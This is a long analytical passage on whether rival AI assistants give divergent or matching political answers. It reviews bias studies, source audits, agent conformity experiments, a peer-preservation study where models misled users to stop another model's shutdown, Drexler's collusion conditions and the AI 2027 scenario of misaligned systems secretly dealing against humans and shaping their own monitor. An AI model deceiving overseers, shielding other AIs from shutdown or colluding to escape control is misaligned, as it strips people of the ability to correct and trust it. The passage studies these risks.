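Developers have some reason to copy Gemini. When the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers showed AI answers to 10,000 Americans, people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. If that preference decides which assistant people choose, competition will lead each system to present more arguments and contradict the others less.

Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. This is fair, since 30 words leave little space for a second side, and the original study had allowed longer answers.

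### Grok moves away from the others

Grok's political answers did not always differ from those of other chatbots. Rowley (2024), in *The AI Chatbots Are Rooting for Kamala*, asked five models, including Grok, whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris had the right policies on issues such as healthcare and abortion. Every answer but one was Harris. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* later reported on seven chatbots that took political quizzes, and only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington changed.

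*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) studied six models before Sweden's election in September. The researchers asked each model to write 77 kinds of text in Swedish, including speeches, opinion pieces and press releases, about 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular voter guides. Each request came in neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model then rated the texts from −2 (entirely against the proposal) to +2 (entirely for it). The researchers had not finished checking these ratings against human ones when they published.

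On the neutral requests, the scores of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and GPT across the proposals had average correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 with those of the other models, while Grok's average was 0.63. But GPT's scores differed from the others' by an average of 0.43 points, compared with 0.35 for Grok, because GPT mostly wrote neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents Grok as the only model that stood out.

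Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. It averaged +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about zero. It was also more favourable to imprisoning children and to deporting people immediately for minor offences, scoring about +1.4 on both, compared with +0.6 for the others. These proposals are closer to the schoolteacher's problem than tax rates are, because they concern what a state may do to people.

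The other five models still scored above zero on both proposals. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when the request was neutral. The same five models even scored about +0.8 both on introducing a third legal gender and on repealing the existing law on gender recognition. The wording of the requests probably explains much of this, since one of the "neutral" requests was for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

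When asked to argue against a proposal, each of the six models did so at least 97 percent of the time. Any of them could probably write a good leaflet for a Swedish dissenter or for the government's press office.

The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), which used another voter guide, is less reassuring. It reports that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, and that they were in the political centre or to the left of it.

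### Two models and nearly 500 races

The sharpest disagreement appeared shortly before the American midterm elections in November. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. It told the models to give one name and not to hedge. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok recommended Republicans in 92 percent of its answers and GPT recommended Democrats in 97 percent. They chose the same candidate in fewer than 10 percent of races.

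Party preference alone would produce almost exactly this result. Suppose that every race has one Republican and one Democrat, and that the models' choices have nothing in common beyond those percentages. They would then agree in

0.92 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.97 ≈ 0.105

of the races, or about one in ten. A voter who consulted both would learn which party each model favours but very little about the candidates. Parikh did find that Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment.

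Parikh later reran 30 of the races without web search. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in five races. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. He concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds.

UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* also reports that every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens, or pieces of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. Nobody outside xAI seems to know what these tokens contained, but they might have affected where Grok looked for information. If Grok's politics depend mostly on its searches and instructions, its developer could reverse them quickly without training a new model.

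### Why the tests conflict

Most people who ask an assistant about an election don't see answers like these. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to name a candidate when Convovo first asked, although Parikh said simple prompts could get around the refusals. Convovo, Schaul, and Bruinsma and colleagues all used programming interfaces, which let software send questions to a model without the app's usual instructions or memory of the user.

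For Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states asked the ChatGPT app the same questions from their own accounts in the last days before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of the answers. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation.

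These preliminary results suggest that flattery on election questions is weaker than chatbot tests might lead people to fear. It is also hard to notice. The answers seemed to differ in what they emphasised, while their tone and sources hardly changed.

Asking a model for its opinion can also give a different result from asking it to make a decision. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire that 184 members of parliament had also completed. All 66 fell within a narrow area left of the parliament's centre. By his measure, the leading models from 19 families agreed 92 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for politicians within a single party.

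He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini nearly always refused when asked in German, so he analysed the other eight. They had agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but in the referendums they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 percentage points. A model's political position on the questionnaire did not predict whether it would vote with the left or the right.

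The models also became less alike. Grok and Mistral's model mostly voted no, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral's model in 8. No other model's share of yes votes was reliably far from half. A system that rejects nearly every change would oppose the governor's emergency decree when he proposed it and oppose repealing it a year later.

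Some models in the referendum test may have been trained on the results, since the votes took place between 2021 and 2026. GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority in 47 of 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest, which looks more like memorization than political judgment. If so, the differences between its answers and those of other models partly reflect which results each model memorized.

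The same assistant could also give two Swiss citizens opposite advice because they asked in different languages. Barmettler asked about each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 was consistent across the four languages 98 percent of the time, but Mistral's model was consistent only 50 percent of the time.

### Which governments do they defend?

Questions about party preferences are a poor substitute for questions about the abuse of power. The latter are more common in research on international politics. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, wording each question in three ways and counting the answer that each model gave most often. All nine leaned the same way on eight issues according to the paper's introduction, but on eleven according to its detailed results. For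 example, all nine answered that Ukraine was justified in its war with Russia and that the Gulf monarchies treat foreign workers unfairly.

Nine models are fewer than nine independent voices here, because four came from OpenAI. Several were also small or old.

Across these tests, the models contradicted each other about domination most clearly when they were asked about China. Eight models answered that China is violating human rights in Xinjiang and does not respect minorities' rights. DeepSeek, which comes from a Chinese company, gave the opposite answer to both questions. It supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China. Gemini and Mistral agreed with it about China's rule over Tibet, and Mistral also agreed about the construction of artificial islands.

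Developers in different countries can thus disclose what a single country's developers might not. The American models' answers did not defend the American government in the same way, since all of them described American foreign policy as imperialist. But that was one broad question, and general criticism of foreign policy causes a developer less trouble than evidence about a particular official.

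Changing the language of the question affected the answers more than any other method Alali and colleagues tried. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the question was in. A dissenter who writes in her government's language might therefore get an answer closer to her government's position than a foreigner writing in another language would, even from the same system.

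Asking a system which side is right can miss unequal treatment in how it describes the facts. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven models descriptions of war crimes, genocide and other violations of international law, then swapped the names of the aggressor and the victim, changing nothing else. An even-handed model should have given equivalent answers. Another model scored the differences in wording, blame, legal standards and so on from 0 to 15.

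All seven models, from American, European and Chinese developers, treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than invented countries or those without recent conflicts. The gap ranged from 0.5 points for a Google model to 2.1 for one of Alibaba's. Some models analysed a scenario with one country as the aggressor but refused it or rejected its premise when the names were reversed. A reader who compares rival models may notice the unequal treatment if they favour different countries, but probably won't if they favour the same ones.

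### What the systems read before answering

AI systems usually search the web for information on current elections, so competitors could also differ because they use different sources. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races for 18 days before the midterms. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, along with the models' searches and citations.

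Most pairs of models shared less than 10 percent of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, and almost a fifth were to candidates' own sites. Claude rarely cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. It searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers but for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent. A voter who asked both GPT and Claude would therefore have heard about different parts of the race, which is useful even if neither contradicted the other.

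But different websites can carry the same information. GPT's most-used news outlet was the Associated Press, while Claude's was Yahoo, which republishes a lot of reporting from other organisations, including the Associated Press. A comparison of links would count the same article on both sites as two sources. And if Bennett is right that journalists follow the range of debate among officials, even newspapers that do their own reporting may leave out the same things.

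Grok's most-used outlet was the *New York Times*. But in Convovo's results, Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. The requests may explain the difference. An open question about a race can lead a system to news reports, while a system asked to name one candidate has more reason to look for endorsements.

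Seven rival chatbots all cited partisan websites that look like local newspapers when NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, tested them with election questions. The questions involved 12 of these websites, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, with rates ranging from 29 percent for Grok to 71 percent for ChatGPT. Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

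NewsGuard chose its questions with these sites in mind, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower. It also sells a product to people who worry about this problem. Still, the audit shows how someone with no influence over AI developers could reach the users of several competing AI systems at once. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 12 percent, and NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often.

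Systems may also disagree because one of them is wrong. Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

### Where AI companies have a stake

Competition may not correct a bias that benefits every developer. For example, Collina and colleagues' theorem does not apply when developers all have an interest in people relying on AI. The obvious places to look for such a bias are questions about AI itself: how strictly governments should regulate AI companies, how far people should trust AI advice, and whether a developer has behaved badly.

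There is little evidence on how AI systems answer political questions about AI. None of the 24 issues that Alali and colleagues studied concerned AI, and the main results of the American, Swedish and Swiss tests are about parties, migration, crime and other familiar subjects. Systems that seem to disagree widely in those tests could all give the same self-interested answer about AI regulation.

*DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, tested models from five companies for manipulative behaviour and found that some favoured their own developer's products. Competition should make this favouritism fairly easy to spot. OpenAI gains nothing if ChatGPT promotes Gemini, so someone who asks both assistants which is better can see that their answers conflict.

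A preference for AI in general would be harder to detect. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues had models choose between products, academic papers and films using descriptions written by people or by models. Models from several developers tended to choose the items that a model had described, generally more strongly than people did. The models may only have preferred the style, and such a preference is very different from opposing AI regulation, but the result shows that rival systems can share a preference for the work of AI systems. Mazeika and colleagues' finding that some models placed their own existence above human wellbeing is more alarming, but it came from choices between short descriptions of outcomes, so it is uncertain what those models would tell a user who asked about a proposed law.

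Developers' business interests may also affect which sources their systems use. In Convovo's study, GPT often relied on the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, which all have content partnerships with OpenAI, and Grok cited Musk's social network X in 41 percent of its answers. These sources are popular anyway, and a partnership may simply make a publisher's articles easier for a system to read. Even so, a system asked whether such partnerships are good for journalism may come from a developer that has paid for one.

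A little evidence also suggests that developers don't always encourage reliance. The ChatGPT and Grok consumer apps mostly declined to recommend candidates, though recommending them freely would presumably have made the apps more important to their users. But developers also benefit from a reputation for neutrality, so this restraint might not extend to subjects that nobody is checking.

The method Abboud and colleagues used for countries could make a better test. Researchers could describe a company that hid a dangerous fault in its product, then change only the company's name, using each AI developer in turn and then a drug company. Each system would rate the seriousness of the misconduct from 1 to 10. If ChatGPT were lenient only towards OpenAI, and Gemini only towards Google, comparing their ratings would reveal both biases. But if every system gave all the AI developers a 5 and the drug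 company a 7, comparing only the ratings of AI developers would show perfect agreement and no sign of favouritism.

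## Would AI systems from rival developers coordinate with each other?

Suppose the schoolteacher asks assistants from three companies whether the governor may jail people without trial, and all three answer that his emergency powers allow it. This agreement could have several causes, and the teacher would see the same answers in each case. Perhaps the companies trained the systems on the same legal commentary, and each would have given this answer even if the others did not exist. Perhaps the systems exchanged messages, and two of them adopted the third's answer. Or perhaps each one leaves out the case against the governor because it expects the others to do the same.

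The remedy depends on why the systems agree. If training has made them similar, using different training data could help. Drift towards agreement in conversation is easier to prevent, by having each system answer before it sees what the others wrote. Neither measure is enough against deliberate coordination, which continues until one of the systems has a reason to stop cooperating.

### Telling the three apart

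Researchers could first question each system alone, without web access or messages from the others. If the systems already agree, contact is not the cause. If they agree only after exchanging messages, researchers could rerun the exchange with different mixes of starting answers. If the agreement comes from drift, the group should settle on whichever answer was most common at the start, so a group in which most systems first called the jailings illegal would end up agreeing that they were. Systems with a common aim would tend towards the same answer wherever they started.

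Questioning each system separately can't fully rule out coordination, because the systems might act together by predicting each other. To detect this, researchers could tell one assistant that the others have already published the prisoners' names. If it then publishes them too, its earlier silence depended on what it expected the others to do. But an assistant that simply follows the majority would also change its answer. The researchers would need another version of the test, in which the others will never learn what this assistant did and so can't reciprocate. That would usually matter to a system that was keeping a bargain, but one that follows the majority would have no reason to care.

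### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) ran the best-known experiment on drift, reported in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They formed groups of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act without step-by-step instructions. Each group started evenly split between two meaningless options named by letters. The researchers then showed one agent at a time a list of the others' choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them to agree.

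In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did.

For nine of the ten models, one formula described the agents' choices well. If m is the share of the group supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, the chance that the next agent picks the first option is

P = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1],

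where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Suppose that 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. With β at 0, the next agent in effect tosses a coin. With β at 1, it picks the first option about 60 percent of the time, which is the support that option already has, so the lead doesn't grow. With β at 3.75, it does so 82 percent of the time, and the lead grows quickly.

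To reach complete agreement within a reasonable time, a group needs a β above about half the natural logarithm of its size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size above which its agents rarely all agree. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups. All of these models are now old.

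But every group consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT agents and Claude agents would do together. The agents also had no basis for choosing except what the rest of the group had chosen. When the options were called "yes" and "no", the models favored "yes" so strongly that even a unanimous group did not reliably sway the next agent. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the result shows a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

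Two follow-up studies, not yet peer-reviewed, come closer to politics. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes tests of nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about subjects such as environmental policy and social justice. Groups of 50 agents often settled for a long time on a position that went against the agents' own leanings, because early exchanges had created a false majority. A few agents programmed never to give way could change the whole group's position, and the change lasted after the researchers removed them. In principle, someone could therefore change what a group of agents concludes without any influence over the agents' developers.

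In the other follow-up, models that answered simple visual questions perfectly when alone gave wrong answers after learning a group had chosen them. They conformed more to groups of "scientists" or "judges" than to groups of "kids" or "chatbots". An AI system might therefore resist a rival's answer better if it knows the answer came from an AI system.

### Persuasion across company lines

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) paired models from different developers. The seven models, which anyone can download, came from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. They had to decide whether a statement was positive or negative, whether it was sarcastic, and whether the answer to a factual question was yes or no.

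Two models first answered separately. When they disagreed, the researchers showed one model the other's answer and explanation and asked it to reconsider. They repeated each step ten times and measured how much more likely the model became to give the other's answer. They scaled this from 0, for no influence, to 1, for the largest possible shift.

Most scores were above 0.5, and many were above 0.75. Google's larger model, Gemma 27B, was the easiest to sway, although it gave nearly the same answers every time when working alone. It scored 0.89 on sarcasm. OpenAI's model contradicted itself on more than half of the sarcasm items when working alone, yet it was the hardest to sway, with a score of 0.28. A system that gives the teacher the same answer ten times in a row may therefore still change it after one message from another system.

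Persuasion depended more on the listener than on the speaker, and the effect of mixing developers varied by pair. OpenAI's model yielded 17 to 79 percent less to other developers' models than to copies of itself, depending on the task. Meta's larger model yielded 13 to 27 percent more to other developers' models. In roughly 7 to 15 percent of exchanges, the listener favored its original answer more strongly afterward. Small models were often as persuasive as large ones.

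A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake, and the influence score doesn't separate corrections from errors. The questions also weren't political. Still, when a company has one developer's system check another's work, the checker may drop a correct objection because it has read the explanation it was supposed to check. Recording each system's first answer before it sees anyone else's would help.

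### Protecting another model

Agents can also spread a message together. In USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), researcher Luca Luceri says that even simple agents can amplify each other and push shared narratives online without human control. The research concerned information operations, so it is mainly a warning about what a propagandist could automate. It doesn't show that ordinary assistants from competing companies would coordinate against their own users.

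The closest evidence for such coordination comes from Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. They gave a model a routine task, such as assessing another model's work, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done honestly. The model learned only how the two had worked together in the past, and nobody asked it to protect the other model.

All eight models in the study sometimes disobeyed instructions to protect another model, for instance by misleading the user. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three models from Chinese developers: GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The rates varied by model and task. In one kind of test, Gemini 3 Flash protected a peer with a good record in 99.7 percent of trials, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other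 AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Protection was weaker for uncooperative peers but did not disappear. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, so the user could see that it was disobeying.

The results don't show whether a model would do as much for a competitor's product. The main comparison was between peers that had cooperated well and those that had not, rather than between developers. In one transcript, quoted in Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances*, Gemini 3 defends a "Gemini Agent 2", apparently a related model. It would be easy to rerun the tests with the same peer under different companies' names.

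*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the researchers suggested the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity". Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models behaved this way.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an outside replication, gives a good reason to doubt the solidarity explanation. It repeated the tests on five of the models and mostly found effects in the same direction, though not always of the same size. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model. The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. Loyalty to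 other AI systems does not easily explain this result, although a test of this size could miss a small difference.

Competition between persuaders could still weaken if AI systems are lenient towards everyone. If each developer's model is too lenient towards whatever it assesses, rival systems will understate each other's faults without having agreed to do so. This would be another similarity produced by training, although it would look like a conspiracy from outside.

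The same replication mentions the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission. Those agents all belonged to one developer, so the incident does not show that systems from rival developers would cooperate.

### Why a conspiracy of many systems might be fragile

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that design choices can keep very capable AI systems from all siding with each other against people, which is the usual fear. People could then get trustworthy answers from a set of systems without trusting any one of them, by having some propose answers and others look for faults in those answers.

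Drexler restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) and listed conditions that help AI systems collude. Collusion is easier if there are few systems, if they have similar histories and goals, and if the plan can survive some defections. It also helps if the systems can communicate freely, if they face the same situation repeatedly and can see what the others did, and if they all know that these conditions hold. Reversing the conditions makes collusion fragile. Drexler thinks designers have ordinary reasons to reverse them, since varied proposals and independent critics also produce better answers.

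Having many AI systems makes a shared secret harder to keep only if the systems are varied enough to make different decisions. Suppose 20 systems know a secret, each has a 90 percent chance of keeping it, and a single leak is enough to expose it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If they are so alike that they all make the same decision, the chance is 90 percent, the same as with one system.

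Drexler was writing about systems that somebody sets up carefully, but the market for AI assistants has several of the features he warns about. It has only a few leading developers, and their models make similar mistakes. Their systems can read each other's published answers on the web, and De Marzo and colleagues note that Google has released a protocol for connecting agents built with different software. Assistants also answer the same kinds of question repeatedly, so a system could learn how its rivals behave.

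Coordination between AI systems can be vulnerable to defectors, which favours pluralism. If the systems are hiding a list of prisoners, one honest assistant can reveal it, provided that enough people use that assistant and believe it. But if the aim is only to keep most people calm about the imprisonments, the plan can survive a dissenting system with few users.

### A bargain between enemies

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how rival systems might reach a deal. This happens in one of the scenario's two endings, where the United States and China keep racing. By 2028 the leading American system, Agent-5, is far more capable than any human and secretly works for its own goals. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, also has goals its developers did not intend, which differ from Agent-5's. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it could. The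 two agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese systems make the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Both governments respond by giving their AI systems more control. The systems still contradict each other about which country is the threat, but they give the same advice on whether people should hand military decisions to AI, which is the question that matters for domination.

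In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American companies are within about a month of each other, but the extra competitors don't prevent a treaty. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, a new ruling system called Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25 percent of the resources in space and another to 50 percent, and leaves the rest to people. The scenario is a story, and AI Futures Project compares the task of writing it to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story also involves only two main systems, so it doesn't contradict Drexler's claim that a large and varied set would find collusion harder.

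### Where the two arguments part

Different goals alone do not stop two systems from making a deal. Suppose each wants control of the world's resources for its own purpose, and people will shut both down if they discover this. A coin toss for control would give each system half of what it wants on average, while exposure would give it nothing. Both would prefer the coin toss, even though neither cares about the other's goal. The deal is worthless only if their interests are exactly opposed, like those of a prosecutor and a defence lawyer over a verdict. One system may well betray the other later, but by then people may have lost the power to benefit from the betrayal.

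Drexler's argument allows for systems that might try to deceive people, but it requires someone to control what each system knows and which others it can communicate with. In *AI 2027*, people have already lost that control, because Agent-5 designed much of the system that is supposed to monitor it. The two arguments are therefore partly about different stages, and precautions that work while people do the monitoring may fail once they have delegated it.

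They also differ on whether AI systems can make and keep deals. Human enemies often can't, because each side fears that the other will cheat. Kokotajlo and colleagues propose that the two systems jointly design a successor that is bound to obey their treaty, and gradually let it replace them. If one side broke the treaty when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight both its opponent and the successor, which would already run 30 percent of that side's infrastructure. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that nobody can build such a successor today, because nobody can reliably give a very capable system a chosen goal. The two systems would also have to check that the replacement was really happening on both sides.

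Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* calls the deal between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 implausible because the two systems are so unequal in power and negotiation would be difficult. DeepCent-2 is only slightly superhuman, so it isn't obvious why Agent-5 would offer it anything. Agent-5 might do so because DeepCent-2 could warn the Chinese government. If so, the deal depends on how much that warning would matter.

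The system stays silent while its share of the bargain is worth more than exposing the plan, just as Geddes's faction under a dictator stays loyal while its share is worth more than a plot. Suppose its share is worth 50, a warning that people believe and act on in time is worth 60, and a warning that fails is worth nothing. If the warning has a 50 percent chance of working, exposing the plan is worth 30 on average, so the system stays silent. If the chance is 90 percent, exposing the plan is worth 54, so the system exposes it.

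People can raise the chance that an AI system's warning about a plot succeeds by keeping their own means of checking it, so that they don't have to rely on other AI systems. They have less control over what the system gains from a successful warning, because a system that reveals a plot also reveals that it could have joined one. Its developer might shut it down or retrain it as a precaution. The system would have to believe any promise not to do so, and a frightened government might break that promise.

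Mutual silence between senders is a similar concern in formal models of persuasion, and researchers could look for it in existing systems. They could give an assistant evidence that a competitor's product misleads its users, and an approved way to report it. In half of the trials, the competitor's product would hold equally damaging evidence about the assistant. If the assistant reported the fault less often in those trials, without being told to protect itself or the competitor, that would be much better evidence of a bargain than any number of matching answers.

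## Could owners or governments bring rival AI systems into line?

Peru in the 1990s had opposition parties, courts and competing television channels, but Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the secret police for President Alberto Fujimori, secretly bought the cooperation of most of them. He made the people he bribed sign receipts and filmed many of them taking the money, so that he could ruin anyone who turned against him. After the government fell, these records showed how much he had paid to silence each kind of critic.

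### The price of silence in Peru

McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used the receipts and videos to estimate what Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000.

| Whom he paid | Usual monthly payment | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges (a guess) |
| The three best-paid television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million for all channels |

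McMillan and Zoido think television owners could demand large bribes mainly because of their bargaining power. The owners were also richer than judges, so small bribes would hardly have tempted them. Fujimori's party was ten votes short of a majority in Congress, and Montesinos had 69 opposition members to choose from, so if one asked for too much, he could try another. He needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. But a single popular channel could expose him even if he had bought all the rest, so every owner could hold out for a high price.

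Viewers who saw a scandal on the evening news also knew that their neighbours had seen it, which made it less risky to protest.

Force cost the government less money than bribery, but it provoked public opposition. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over his news programmes. After the channel reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income, the government took away Ivcher's Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a judge friendly to the government handed control to the minority shareholders. These moves led to demonstrations in Lima, a protest from Peru's bishops and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

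Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to the newspaper *El Comercio*, whose owners valued its reputation. Montesinos had dismissed the paper's 80,000 copies as too few to matter. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a video of Montesinos paying another congressman to change sides, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. The bigger channels then broadcast it too, although Montesinos had threatened to take them down with him, and the government collapsed.

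### Why more outlets cost more to silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models this kind of bargain. A government has something to hide, and n news outlets have proof of it. The outlets that publish the story share an audience worth a. If even one publishes, all voters learn the truth and the government loses r, the value of staying in power.

The government might hope to pay each outlet only its share of the audience, a/n. But once all the others have agreed to keep quiet, an outlet that refuses has the story to itself and earns the whole of a. Each one must therefore receive a. Delivering a bribe also has costs, such as the risk of prosecution, so the government spends τ for every unit that reaches an outlet. Buying everyone's silence is worthwhile only if

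n × τ × a ≤ r.

Suppose that staying in power is worth 100, the audience is worth 10 and τ is 2. Silencing each outlet then costs 20, so the government can afford to silence five outlets but not six. If it could pay each outlet only for its share of the audience, the total cost would be 20 however many outlets there were.

Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Chief executives had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned much of the newspaper market, and 5.2 years elsewhere. The average was 10.8 years where five newspapers had more than three-quarters of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and do not claim it shows causation. Long-serving rulers may also acquire more newspapers.

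Having more outlets adds no protection if they all have the same owner. Someone who owns three outlets and silences all of them gives up a, not three times a, so n should count owners rather than outlets. An owner with other businesses is also easier to reward. The carmaker FIAT controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers, and a government could reward it by restricting car imports from Asia. A government could similarly reward AI developers that need permits for data centres or sell other services to ministries.

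It also fails if the government can apply legal pressure at little cost. Suppose the government can impose a loss L on any outlet that publishes, at no cost to itself. It then needs to pay each outlet only a − L to stay silent, for a total cost of n × τ × (a − L). Once L is as large as a, the government pays nothing, however many outlets there are. Ivcher's case shows that punishing one owner can be expensive, but a general law applies to every company at once without singling anyone out.

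Finally, one honest outlet has to be enough to inform the public. If most people ignore or distrust it, the government can leave it alone. Splitting the same audience among more outlets can make this more likely, because each outlet becomes smaller and poorer.

AI developers are probably also easy to silence because they would gain little business by exposing a scandal. A television channel that breaks one gains viewers the same night, but people use assistants for programming, letters and homework, and few would switch because one system was more honest about a governor's jailings. A developer's silence should therefore be cheap to buy, and it might even keep quiet without payment to avoid trouble.

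### One law for every Chinese developer

China's government can regulate rival AI developers together instead of bribing each one. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Developers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

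*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from a Chinese standards committee, set out tests for compliance. Developers had to assemble at least 500 questions that their system should refuse to answer, and the system had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. They also had to assemble at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and it could refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A developer therefore could not have its system decline every political question.

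In this case, L is large and the government can easily bring developers into line. A tenth Chinese developer would have to meet the same requirements as the other nine. It might add variety on many subjects, but very little on whether citizens may resist the state.

The rules do not cover services offered only abroad. But DeepSeek's answers also favored the Chinese government in tests by foreign researchers, so a developer may carry its restrictions into other markets. Foreigners can compare its answers with those of American systems, but most people in China cannot easily do so because the leading American assistants do not officially operate there.

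### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The U.S. federal government has mainly used its power as a customer. President Trump signed an order in July 2025 telling agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as accepting that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

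Few people object to neutrality in principle, but when the government is the customer, it decides what counts as neutral, and people may want to criticise that same government. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. Trump thus named one side of a political dispute as a source of bias before anyone had tested a model.

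That December, Trump's budget director told agencies to put both principles into their contracts and to make it possible to dismiss suppliers who refuse to correct violations (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). Agencies may ask for the results of political bias tests and for a model's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it. He advised them not to demand the model's weights.

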